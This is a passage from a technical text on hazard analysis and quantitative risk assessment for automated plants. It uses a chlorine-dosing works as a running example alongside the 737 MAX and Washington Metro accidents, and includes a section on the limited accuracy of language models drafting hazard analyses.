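| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Keeps up a storm dose after demand has fallen (hazard 2) | Reopens it while overdosed water is still in the tank (hazard 2) |

Each entry has to state the circumstances, because closing the outlet is sometimes the right action. It also has to describe the actual state of the water; the next step deals with the controller's estimate of that state. The analyst may not drop an entry just because a safeguard exists. The trip might stop an overdose, but the analysis assumes the worst case, in which it doesn't. This rule helps prevent overreliance on safeguards, which can lead analysts to drop a problem before anyone has examined it.

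Leveson and Thomas say that every unsafe command provably belongs to one of the four kinds, but an analyst can still fail to think of the circumstances that make a command unsafe.

In the fourth step, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could happen. The controller could fail physically, follow a bad rule or receive an unsafe instruction from another controller. It could also have a wrong picture of the process. The handbook calls this picture a process model, or a mental model when the controller is a person. The analyst also considers correct commands that have no effect, for instance because the outlet valve has lost power.

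If the analyser reads half the true value and the river's chlorine demand is 1, the controller raises the dose from 2 to 3, which makes the true residual 2.

The operator sees a residual of 1 and no alarm. The dose has risen to 3, but rain could have raised the demand to 2, which would leave a residual of 3 − 2 = 1. The operator's belief that this happened is false but agrees with every number on the screen, so neither watching the screen more closely nor training on how the controller works will correct it.

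The scenario suggests that the operator needs either a measurement of the residual that is independent of the controller's analyser, or a separate measurement of the river water to show whether demand has really risen. A second analyser could reveal the error within minutes, whereas a hand test once a shift could leave it undetected for almost eight hours.

In another scenario, a hand test correctly gives 2 while the analyser shows 1, but the operator assumes the test was done badly. FirstEnergy's operator made a similar mistake in 2003 when he dismissed a correct report that his alarms hadn't confirmed. A written rule would help, such as one requiring the operator to repeat the test at once and close the outlet if the result is the same.

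The fourth step of STPA is the least mechanical. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help new practitioners who may get stuck and partly to make gaps easier to find.

### Everyday variation

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by Erik Hollnagel, starts from how people normally work. For each activity, the analyst describes the input, the output, the time available, the resources, what must be true beforehand and what guides the work. The analyst then looks for ways normal variation in several activities could combine to cause trouble.

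Suppose a technician at the chlorine works calibrates the analyser against the operator's hand test. The operator takes a sample at ten o'clock, when the residual is 0.8. A chemical delivery keeps the technician busy until eleven, when the residual is back at 1 and the analyser correctly reads 1. The technician adjusts the analyser to match the ten o'clock sample, so it now reads 20% low. The controller raises the dose until the reading returns to 1, by which point the true residual is 1.25. Deliveries and changes in the river are both routine, and neither would look like a fault.

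An STPA analyst could list "bad calibration" as a cause of a wrong reading without discovering how the calibration might go wrong. FRAM adds most to the analysis of work that people constantly adapt, such as maintenance, shift handovers and manual operation. It would add little to the analysis of a relay that opens a breaker in a tenth of a second.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX considered people but relied on assumptions about how they would behave. The aircraft's MCAS software, described earlier, could wrongly push the nose down by moving the stabiliser in the tail. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

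The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed this danger. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation "major", meaning it would be rare and might reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload. The two more serious classes were "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so a rating that was too low could weaken all three.

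The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to counter it and follow a procedure from memory, without needing exceptional skill or strength. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed them.

Boeing also had pilots assess the problem in a simulator. It moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. On the accident flights, the bad sensor reading also set off airspeed and altitude disagreement alerts and the stick shaker, which warns of a stall.

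Three crews faced this combination, and they responded in three different ways.

- On the Lion Air flight before the first crash, the crew switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. They went through three checklists and flew on to their destination using manual trim.
- On the next flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew kept countering it with the switches on their control wheels, but didn't fully counter the last few movements.
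- The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. The aircraft was still badly trimmed, and the flight data suggest that electric trim was on again about half a minute before the crash.

None of these responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Even the crew who landed safely took some time to work out what to do. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could produce, and that it develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found the existing ways of assessing human error unsatisfactory.

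Boeing told the NTSB that its test examined the pilots' response to MCAS regardless of the cause. Isolating one effect this way was reasonable, but it was poorly suited to finding out what a crew would face. An FMEA that traced every effect of a faulty sensor would have listed MCAS activation and the resulting alerts in the same row. In an STPA, analysts would have examined why a pilot might not switch off the trim. Neither method would have guaranteed a better result, because an analyst who is sure that pilots will respond immediately can build that assumption into any analysis.

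The chlorine works could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. A drill that sets off only the high-chlorine alarm tests only whether operators can respond to that alarm. A real electrical fault could disable the analyser, the flow meter and part of the screen at once, setting off a dozen alarms. The drill should reproduce the fault and all its effects.

### Comparing the methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, especially in software and in systems where nothing had failed. They also say that it took much less time and money. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they are promoting the method, and their handbook cites presentations at workshops devoted to it.

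The first half of the claim is still plausible. A method that looks for unsafe commands from working equipment should find more of them than one that starts with broken parts. But a longer list isn't necessarily better, since an analyst can split one scenario into five. In a fair comparison, equally skilled teams would analyze the same plant for the same number of hours, and outsiders would judge which findings were distinct and real.

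The claim about cost is harder to accept. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe the method as time-consuming, though they were presenting software to speed it up. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that someone already working in system safety can learn it within a few weeks, but a small water company may not employ such a person.

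Even a small plant produces many scenarios to review. The three controllers in the table above have five commands between them, and checking each command for four kinds of unsafe action gives 20 cells. If each cell had two sets of circumstances, and each set had five possible causes, the works would have 200 scenarios.

There is little evidence on how well analysts agree. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how faults combine to cause an accident) for the same system, but gives no data. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 90% agreement between two engineers reviewing hazard analyses from the car industry. These engineers had trained together on the rules and were reviewing existing analyses, so two people writing their own analyses would probably agree less.

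If analysts work separately, their disagreement can help estimate how many scenarios they missed. Suppose two engineers each find 20 scenarios, and 10 of these are the same. The second engineer found half of the first engineer's scenarios, so a rough guess is that the second found half of all the scenarios, which would make about 40 in total. The engineers found 30 between them, which leaves about 10 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to miss the same things.

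A common criticism of STPA is that it doesn't rank its results by likelihood. A plant that has 200 scenarios and can afford ten improvements needs a way to set priorities. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking scenarios by the losses they lead to. This doesn't help much at the chlorine works, where underdosing and overdosing can both make people ill, so most scenarios would rank equally. A guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, treats setting priorities as an extension of the basic method.

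Leveson and Thomas leave out probabilities deliberately. They argue that probabilities only make sense for events that happen at random with a stable pattern, which isn't true of software or people. They also cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. At that rate, 50 aircraft flying ten hours a day would have one such event in about 55 years, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

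This is a good argument against inventing a probability for a software error, but staff at the works can still set priorities. Maintenance records may show how often analysers drift and valves stick. Staff can sensibly deal with a scenario that needs one common fault before one that needs three rare ones, even if they can't estimate the probability of either.

### Using AI to find hazards

Hazard analysis is slow, and language models can produce a draft in minutes. Engineers who use these models can over-rely on them in the same ways that an operator can over-rely on an advisory system.

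In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant drawing and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. A reviewer who judged these worksheets by how professional they looked would be badly misled. The cheapest worksheet cost about a cent, so price is no obstacle to using the models.

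The safeguards were also heavily biased towards procedures, many of which are instructions for people. A plant that accepted such a draft could depend even more on operators to notice and correct faults, when a second instrument or an automatic trip would do the job better.

Wu and colleagues tested nine newer models on hazard analyses of cars that accelerate or produce torque unintentionally. Engineers in the car industry rate how often a situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and how easily they could control the situation, and a standard table converts the three ratings into a safety level. The models were nearly perfect at identifying who was at risk. They were much worse at reproducing the chain of events that experts described, and the best model scored 0.20 out of 1 on this task.

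The models were also poor at rating risk. The best score for the safety level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. They were particularly weak at judging how well people could control the situation, with a best score of 0.216. Boeing got much the same judgement wrong, so it would be a bad one to leave to a model. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. These results come from one type of malfunction in cars, but they give a water company no reason to expect better performance.

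Results from other studies are mixed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT's and Gemini's analyses when they carried out STPA and FRAM on their own. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report high accuracy on STPA tasks, but they tested their software on analyses people had already built, and completing an analysis may well be easier than starting one.

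*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a weak model can still improve safety if it notices hazards that people overlook, and that a false warning usually wastes only some time. If a model finds a third of all hazards, and the hazards it misses are unrelated to the ones the engineer misses, it will find a third of those the engineer missed. This is a good reason to use a model as a second analyst. But a model can produce many false warnings. One of the models in the HAZOP study produced about 34 scenarios per worksheet. At the validity rates in that study, a team would have to reject roughly 22 to 28 of them, and might start to skim the list as operators do with unreliable alarms.

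The order in which the engineer and the AI do the work may also matter. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI's draft will define hazards as the draft does, spend most of the time checking what it already contains, and doubt any finding that the AI didn't make. Managers who see how quickly the draft was produced may also allow less time for the review.

In his example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety issues in a system, and an AI finds 65%. An engineer who reviews the AI's draft with 40% less time finds only 68%. If the engineer does a full analysis first and then asks the AI for gaps, together they find 90%.

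Siddique says these figures are illustrative. The comparison is also uneven, because he cuts the time only for the engineer who reviews a draft. If both engineers have all the time they need, his formulas give 70% for reviewing a draft and 90% for working first. If both lose 40% of their time, the formulas give 68% and about 67%, and the advantage of working first disappears. The model therefore supports letting engineers do their own analysis first, but only if managers don't cut their hours because an AI is available.

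Engineers can also analyse the AI tool itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools of this kind and finds hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports sent out with unresolved errors. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used language models to suggest scenarios. It treats these scenarios as candidates and warns that using models this way can skew which scenarios people consider. At the chlorine works, the team could mark each entry that came from a model and record which version produced it. If that version later proves to miss faults in shared analysers, for example, the team will know which analyses to redo.

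## Calculating risk when safeguards are not independent

A hazard analysis usually identifies more problems than a plant can afford to fix. To choose which to fix, engineers estimate how often each would lead to harm, mostly by multiplication. If a fault occurs once in ten years and a safeguard misses one fault in ten, harm follows about once in a hundred years.

Multiplying how often a fault occurs by the probability that the safeguard fails gives the accident rate only if the fault doesn't make the safeguard more likely to fail. In automated plants it often does, because the controller, the alarm and the operator may all get their information from one instrument.

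### Fault trees and failure on demand

A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the faults that could combine to cause it. If several faults must all happen, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small.

For the chlorine works, the accident could be "overdosed water reaches the town". An AND gate below it has three branches: the control system raises the dose too far, nobody stops the water after the high-chlorine alarm, and the trip doesn't cut power to the pump. The first branch is a frequency, in events per year, and the other two are probabilities of failure on demand (PFD), meaning the chance that a safeguard fails when needed.

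A trip's PFD comes mostly from failures that nobody knows about. The trip normally does nothing, so if its relay sticks in March, the staff find out at the next test or the next overdose. Suppose a trip with a single channel (one sensor, one logic unit and one switch) has hidden dangerous failures at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and a technician tests it every $T$ hours. Like any silent failure, it lasts for half the interval between checks on average, so

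$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a trip has 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.01. It fails dangerously about once in 50 years but is out of action about 1% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to less than 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the test finds every failure. Suppose the yearly test misses a tenth of them, perhaps because the technician checks the relay but not the sensor, and those failures stay hidden until the overhaul done every ten years. The PFD is then about 0.019, nearly double what the formula gives.

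### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards grade safety functions by how reliably they must work. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Each grade, called a safety integrity level (SIL), has a numerical range for the required reliability.

| SIL | PFD, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures an hour, if needed more often or continuously |
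|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The trip above has a PFD just over 0.01, so it only reaches SIL 1. Testing it twice a year would halve the PFD and put it in the SIL 2 band.

The number isn't sufficient, though, because a programming mistake is present from the first day and no test interval will remove it. The standards therefore also require evidence of how engineers specified, built and checked the system, which makes it hard to say whether a learned component could qualify for a level at all. The level also applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the switch, so connecting a "SIL 3" logic unit to a poor analyser doesn't produce a SIL 3 trip.

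### One analyser behind several safeguards

Suppose the dosing control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, the response to the alarm fails 1 time in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. If the three failures are independent, the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ overdoses a year, or one every 10,000 years.

But the alarm uses the controller's analyser. Suppose a fifth of the control failures are analyser faults that also silence the alarm. The alarm response always fails in those cases and fails 1 time in 10 in the rest, so its probability of failing when control fails is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

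| What the analyser faults do | Overdoses a year | One in about |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; all three failures are independent | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Cause a fifth of control failures and silence the alarm | 0.00028 | 3,600 years |
| Cause all control failures and silence the alarm | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Cause a fifth of control failures and disable both the alarm and the trip | 0.02 | 50 years |

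The last row is for a trip without its own instrument. It is 200 times worse than the first row, although each device is just as reliable.

A fault tree gives the right answer if the analyst enters the analyser fault as one event that appears in two branches. Software can then reduce the tree to the smallest combinations of faults that cause the accident. With a separate instrument for the trip, there are two:

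- an analyser fault and a trip failure: 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year
- another control fault, a missed alarm and a trip failure: 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00008 a year

If a controller and an alarm share an analyser, but the analyst writes "controller gets bad reading" in one branch of the fault tree and "alarm gets bad reading" in the other, the software treats them as faults in two different analysers and multiplies their probabilities, which gives a wrong result that looks as precise as the correct one.

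### Layer of protection analysis

Many process companies use a quicker method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The team takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its initial fault occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD). If the result is above the company's target, the gap determines how reliable an additional safety function has to be.

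Because the method is just multiplication, it needs strict rules about what counts as a layer. According to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a layer must be independent of the initial fault and of the other layers. It must also be able to stop the accident, staff must maintain it or keep it in practice, and the company must have evidence for the PFD it claims.

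Under the rules in teaching slides from Purdue University, the team may not count equipment from a control loop as a safeguard if that loop caused the problem. It may count the operator only once and may not count training or maintenance as a layer.

At the chlorine works, these rules remove all credit for the alarm. The estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overdoses a year, compared with 0.00028 from the more careful calculation, so LOPA overestimates the risk here by a factor of about 3.6. That error is reasonable for a method that a team can apply in an afternoon, but it could lead the works to spend money on closing a gap that is partly an artefact of the method. If closing the gap would be expensive, a fault tree is worth the extra effort.

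Suppose the company's target is one overdose in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. It could try to restore the alarm's credit by moving the alarm to the trip's analyser. But if half of the trip's failures come from that analyser, those failures would now disable the alarm too. The works would have about 0.00055 overdoses a year, still well above the target. A cheap improvement is to compare the two analysers continuously and raise an alarm when they disagree, which would usually reveal a fault in either one.

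### Why ordinary control and operators get little credit

Under IEC 61511, a company may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for its ordinary control system, according to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*. That means a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no lower than 0.1. These controls are not built to the safety standard, and staff retune them, switch them to manual and change their programs. To claim more, a company has to design and manage the system as a safety system.

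The standard also limits how many times a control system can appear in one scenario, which Kenexis describes as a maximum of two. If the control system caused the problem, that counts as one, so at most one protective function can be in the same system. A hot-standby controller, which takes over if the first one fails, doesn't count as redundancy. It typically runs the same program on the same readings, so a faulty analyser would give both wrong readings.

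An operator's response to an alarm usually gets a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 at best. Purdue University lists the conditions for this credit: a real alarm rather than just a reading on a screen, someone always present where it sounds, a procedure with training, and about 20 minutes to respond. At the chlorine works, an on-site operator has just 20 minutes after the alarm, so the response barely qualifies, and it would not qualify if the plant had only a technician on call.

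The layer diagram in Purdue University's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* includes "operator supervision" in more than one layer. This fairly describes what operators do, but it also shows how easily a team could count the same person as several independent safeguards.

Equipment also limits the credit. In the example calculations of *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, the hardware alone contributes 0.045 to the PFD with ordinary controls and 0.024 with SIL-rated equipment. Even with a perfect operator, the layer's PFD would stay well above 0.01. For the whole layer to stay within 0.1 on ordinary hardware, the operator must fail no more than about 6% of the time.

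*Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* presents a tool for checking whether the usual 0.1 probability of failure on demand is justified for an operator's response to a particular alarm. Some companies give no credit for human response in their risk calculations, which Process Improvement Institute attributes partly to the difficulty of measuring error rates at a site.

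In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and because its level alarms relied on the same gauge, none of them sounded. A separate switch that should have stopped the filling also failed.

After the accident, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined the analyses that fuel storage companies had submitted. The problems it found included inconsistent treatment of links between the initial fault and the protection layers, and too little attention to human factors. One likely reason is that, as the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) observed, companies give the work to instrument and process safety engineers, even though many of the processes rely on operators for critical tasks.

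### Two trips are less than twice as good as they look

A company could also buy a second, identical trip, so that either one can stop the pump. If each fails 1 time in 100, both will fail together more often than 1 time in 10,000, for two reasons.

The smaller one is that the same technician probably tests both trips on the same day, so both are least reliable at the same time, just before a test. At time $t$ after a test, the chance that both have failed is $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda T)^2/3$ over the test interval $T$, or about 1 in 7,400.

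The larger one is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both trips. Engineers often model it with the beta factor, $\beta$, the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that affect every channel at once. For two channels,

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda T]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

If $\beta$ is 10%, the first term is about 0.0001 and the second about 0.001, so the pair fails about 1 time in 900. The second trip therefore makes failure about nine times less likely, not the hundred times less likely it would be if the trips were independent. A third identical trip would add almost no protection, because it doesn't reduce the second term.

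The choice of $\beta$ affects the result more than any other input, and it is largely a matter of judgement. A scoring checklist in IEC 61508 gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors, depending on factors such as how far apart they are and whether they use different technology. The works can lower $\beta$ by buying the second analyser from another manufacturer, powering it from another circuit and having another technician calibrate it on another day.

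Separate pieces of equipment can still fail from a shared cause that nobody listed. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) describes a July 2006 event at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station. A short circuit outside the station sent an electrical surge through the plant. The reactor began to shut down automatically, but the surge had disabled several of the backup power units, and two of the four emergency diesel generators couldn't start on their own. The control room also lost readings, including the position of the control rods.

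Operators connected the two generators by hand after 22 minutes. If all four subsystems had lost power and nobody had acted within eight hours, the reactor core would most likely have melted. A single fault disabled several safeguards and prevented the operators from seeing whether the rest had worked.

### The Washington Metro collision

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. Several safeguards were meant to keep the trains apart. The automatic control system set each train's maximum speed, staff in a control centre watched the trains on screens, and each train's operator had an emergency brake. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) shows that the first two relied on the same detection equipment.

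This equipment divides the line into sections called track circuits. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end of the section. When a train enters, its wheels divert the signal from the receiver, and a relay drops to indicate "occupied". The design is meant to be fail-safe, because the signal also disappears if the power or a wire fails, and the section then shows as occupied.

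The design wasn't safe against a false signal. On 17 June, a crew replaced a part of one track circuit and had to turn up the transmitter's power to make the circuit work. The electronics were producing an unwanted oscillation, which leaked through the metal equipment rack to the receiver and resembled the real signal. At the higher power, the oscillation was strong enough to hold the relay in the "vacant" position. For the next five days, the circuit detected almost no trains.

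An undetected train received no speed command, which the system treated as an order to stop, but momentum usually carried the train into the next section before it stopped. On 22 June, one train entered the faulty section slowly because of congestion and stopped with its whole length inside. The control system then had no record of it and commanded the train behind to travel at 55 miles per hour.

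The control-centre screens used the same track-circuit data, so they didn't reliably show the stopped train either. The software raised alarms about malfunctioning circuits, but it raised about 8,000 a week across the network, or one every 75 seconds, and many cleared after a minute. The NTSB concluded that controllers couldn't have been expected to notice the danger.

The operator of the second train was the only safeguard with separate information. Her train had paused and then started again, just as it would have if the train ahead had moved on. She applied the emergency brake, but a curve and fencing had hidden the stopped train until it was too late. An analyst who assumed that she would stop in time in 9 cases out of 10 would have ignored how far ahead she could see.

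In 1980, a consultant drew up a fault tree of possible collisions for the Metro but left out failures of the train control components. Leaving out a cause has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and better estimates for the other causes can't correct that. After two near-collisions in 2005, the Metro's engineers developed a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about it.

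The NTSB recommended checking the track data continuously for trains that disappear. This needs no new sensors, because a computer can use the last few minutes of data to infer that a train is still on the track if it entered one section and hasn't appeared in the next. The check would still use track circuits, but it would use the neighbouring ones and the order of events, so one faulty circuit couldn't easily cause it to miss a train. The Metro already had the data, and before the accident its engineers used a program to search past records for such disappearances, but nobody ran it often enough to catch this one.

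After the accident, the Metro switched to manual driving. That may have kept operators more alert, but it didn't make detection more reliable, because manually driven trains got their speed limits from the same circuits.

### Human reliability analysis

To include human error in a fault tree, an analyst needs a human error probability, the estimated chance that someone fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Analysts estimate this probability using human reliability analysis. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

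The analyst breaks the task into steps, gives each an error probability, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the probabilities. At the chlorine works, the operator might miss the alarm 1 time in 100, misjudge what it means 5 times in 100, and close the wrong valve 1 time in 100. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.07. Adding 0.045 for ordinary alarm hardware gives the layer a PFD of 0.11, which is slightly too high for the usual credit. SIL-rated hardware would lower the PFD to 0.09, which is low enough to qualify.

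People's errors also affect one another. An operator who makes one mistake because they misunderstand the plant is likely to make another for the same reason, and a colleague who trusts the operator may not check closely. THERP defines five levels of statistical dependence between two tasks. In the table, $N$ is the chance of failing the second task if the first has no effect on it.

| Statistical dependence | Chance of failing the second task after failing the first | If N = 0.01 | Both fail, if each alone fails 1 time in 100 |
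|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Under high statistical dependence, two checks fail together about 1 time in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. Under the formulas, however careful the second person is, their chance of failing after the first person has failed can't fall below 1 in 20 at low dependence or 1 in 2 at high dependence. A plant that wants better protection has to make the checks less alike, for example by having the second person take a new sample instead of reviewing the first person's figures.

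The analyst picks a level by judging how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. Two analysts could easily choose neighbouring levels, and in this example their answers would differ by a factor of about 2 to 6.

### When the first check is a machine

The same formulas apply only by analogy to a person who checks a machine, such as an operator who has to catch a wrong dose recommended by software. Swain and Guttmann wrote the formulas for two human tasks, and software errors have different causes. But the mechanism is similar, because a wrong recommendation can influence the judgement that is supposed to catch it.

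The life-support experiment by Manzey's group allows a rough comparison. About 7% of the students without software misdiagnosed the last fault, while 43% of those with software followed its wrong diagnosis. All the THERP formulas have the form $a + (1-a)N$, where $a$ is the degree of statistical dependence: 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{0.43 - 0.07}{1 - 0.07} \approx 0.38$$

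which lies between moderate and high. One planted fault and 56 students can't establish a value for control rooms, and the 7% comes from a single mistake. Still, the result is far from zero, so an assessor who treats the operator as an independent check on an advisory system should have to justify it.

### Methods for automated systems

Newer methods pay more attention to what operators of automated plants do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. It considers failures in detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams, and it treats time separately. If $P_c$ is the chance of such a failure with enough time available, and $P_t$ the chance that the response takes too long, the error probability is

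$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

Suppose the operator at the chlorine works needs an average of 10 minutes to respond to the alarm, with a standard deviation of 5, and has 20 minutes available. If response times follow a normal distribution, the operator is too late about 2% of the time. With $P_c$ at 0.07, the total probability of failure is 0.09. If the operator must also wait 15 minutes for a manager's approval, the average response time rises to 25 minutes and the total probability of failure to 0.85. A method that considered only the operator's skill would miss nearly all of this risk, because the delay does not change that skill.

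H-SIA (Human-System Interaction in Autonomy) starts earlier, with how tasks are divided between software and people. Its developers applied it to autonomous ships supervised from shore. The analyst lays out a scenario as a sequence of events, lists the tasks of the software and the people side by side, and marks every point where one needs something from another. The analyst then builds fault trees from this diagram. At the chlorine works, the diagram would show the shared analyser, as the STPA control structure did, before anyone multiplied two probabilities as if they were independent.

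Both methods still require judgement about automation bias. An analyst using IDHEAS must decide how much a believable but wrong recommendation worsens the operator's understanding, and few experiments with professional operators can inform that decision.

### Testing the control room in a simulator

Engineers can also test whether real crews cope in a simulator. In the nuclear industry, the final test of this kind is integrated system validation, which measures the performance of the complete control room, including its equipment, software and staff, to find out whether it supports safe operation.

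One of the papers in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) describes how the Spanish engineering company Tecnatom validates control room designs and modifications. Testers use human reliability analysis to identify the human actions that most affect the plant's risk, then build scenarios around them. Observers who know the scenario in advance record who did what, when, and with which information. From this log, they work out response times, errors and how well the crew communicated. According to the paper, testers should not test only changes to safety systems, because a change to ordinary equipment can also alter operators' tasks or worsen their performance.

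These tests need the complete control room, which exists only near the end of a project, when serious faults are very expensive to fix. Tecnatom therefore recommends smaller tests of individual parts earlier in the project.

Simulator validation is good for finding bad designs but can't confirm a small error probability. If eight crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 takes 29 crews without a failure, and below 1 in 100 takes about 300. No plant has that many crews available. The simulator can show that an alarm is confusing or that a response takes 25 minutes instead of 10, which may be more useful than an error estimate.

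### How good are the human data?

The figures for human error are the weakest part of these calculations. Data is scarce and much of it is old, and THERP dates from control rooms with dials and switches. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

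Incident reports are also a biased source. Lackman and Söderlund note that when an operator quietly prevents an accident, usually nobody files a report. The records therefore contain mostly failures and don't show how often operators succeeded. An analyst who relies on them may underestimate operators.

Researchers have responded by collecting better data. The SACADA and HuREX programmes gather results from full-scale nuclear simulators. Idaho National Laboratory's SHEEP programme uses simpler simulators and has tested 36 students and 36 professional operators. Yang and Park used some of the student data to estimate the statistical dependence between pairs of actions. Their eight published examples range from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

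These estimates are preliminary and very uncertain. Each pair has at most 16 trials and only one or two double failures. In one pair, two students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second, which gives an estimate of 50%, but the true chance could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Every example includes at least one double failure, so the list can't show how common weak links between actions are. Professionals made so few errors on the simple simulator that the researchers couldn't use their results. The new data can't replace the old weights yet, but they suggest that assuming independence is a bad default.

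A plant can collect some of its own data. If each of the chlorine works' five operators responds to one realistic alarm drill a month, the plant will have 30 results in six months. If there are no failures, those results would just about support a claimed failure probability of 0.1, although operators who expect a drill probably respond better than they would on an ordinary night.

Rough estimates of human error are also good enough for many decisions. At the chlorine works, if the alarm response fails 3 times in 10 instead of 1 in 10, there are three times as many overdoses when the safeguards are independent. Connecting the trip to the controller's analyser leads to 200 times as many, so an engineer can see which problem to fix first without an accurate error probability. It would be much less reasonable to multiply several small human error probabilities and conclude that an accident will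 happen once in a million years. To discourage this, US nuclear guidance suggests a floor of about 1 in 100,000 for the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence, even if multiplying the separate figures gives a lower result.

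## Assessing control software that learns from data

To build a trip to a safety integrity level, engineers write a specification, design the trip to meet it and test the trip against it. A learned component has no such specification, so engineers have no basis for most of that work.

Suppose the chlorine works wants to replace its dosing controller with a neural network. The existing controller can't react to a rise in chlorine demand until the water reaches the analyser ten minutes later. The network estimates demand from the river's flow, temperature, acidity and cloudiness, so it can raise the dose before the chlorine residual falls. Engineers trained it on three years of hourly records, and the works has to decide how far to rely on it.

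### What an assessor can no longer check

The main international document on this problem is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a written specification. An engineer can show an assessor the line where a conventional program handles a failed flow meter, but in a neural network any handling of that case is spread over thousands of weights.

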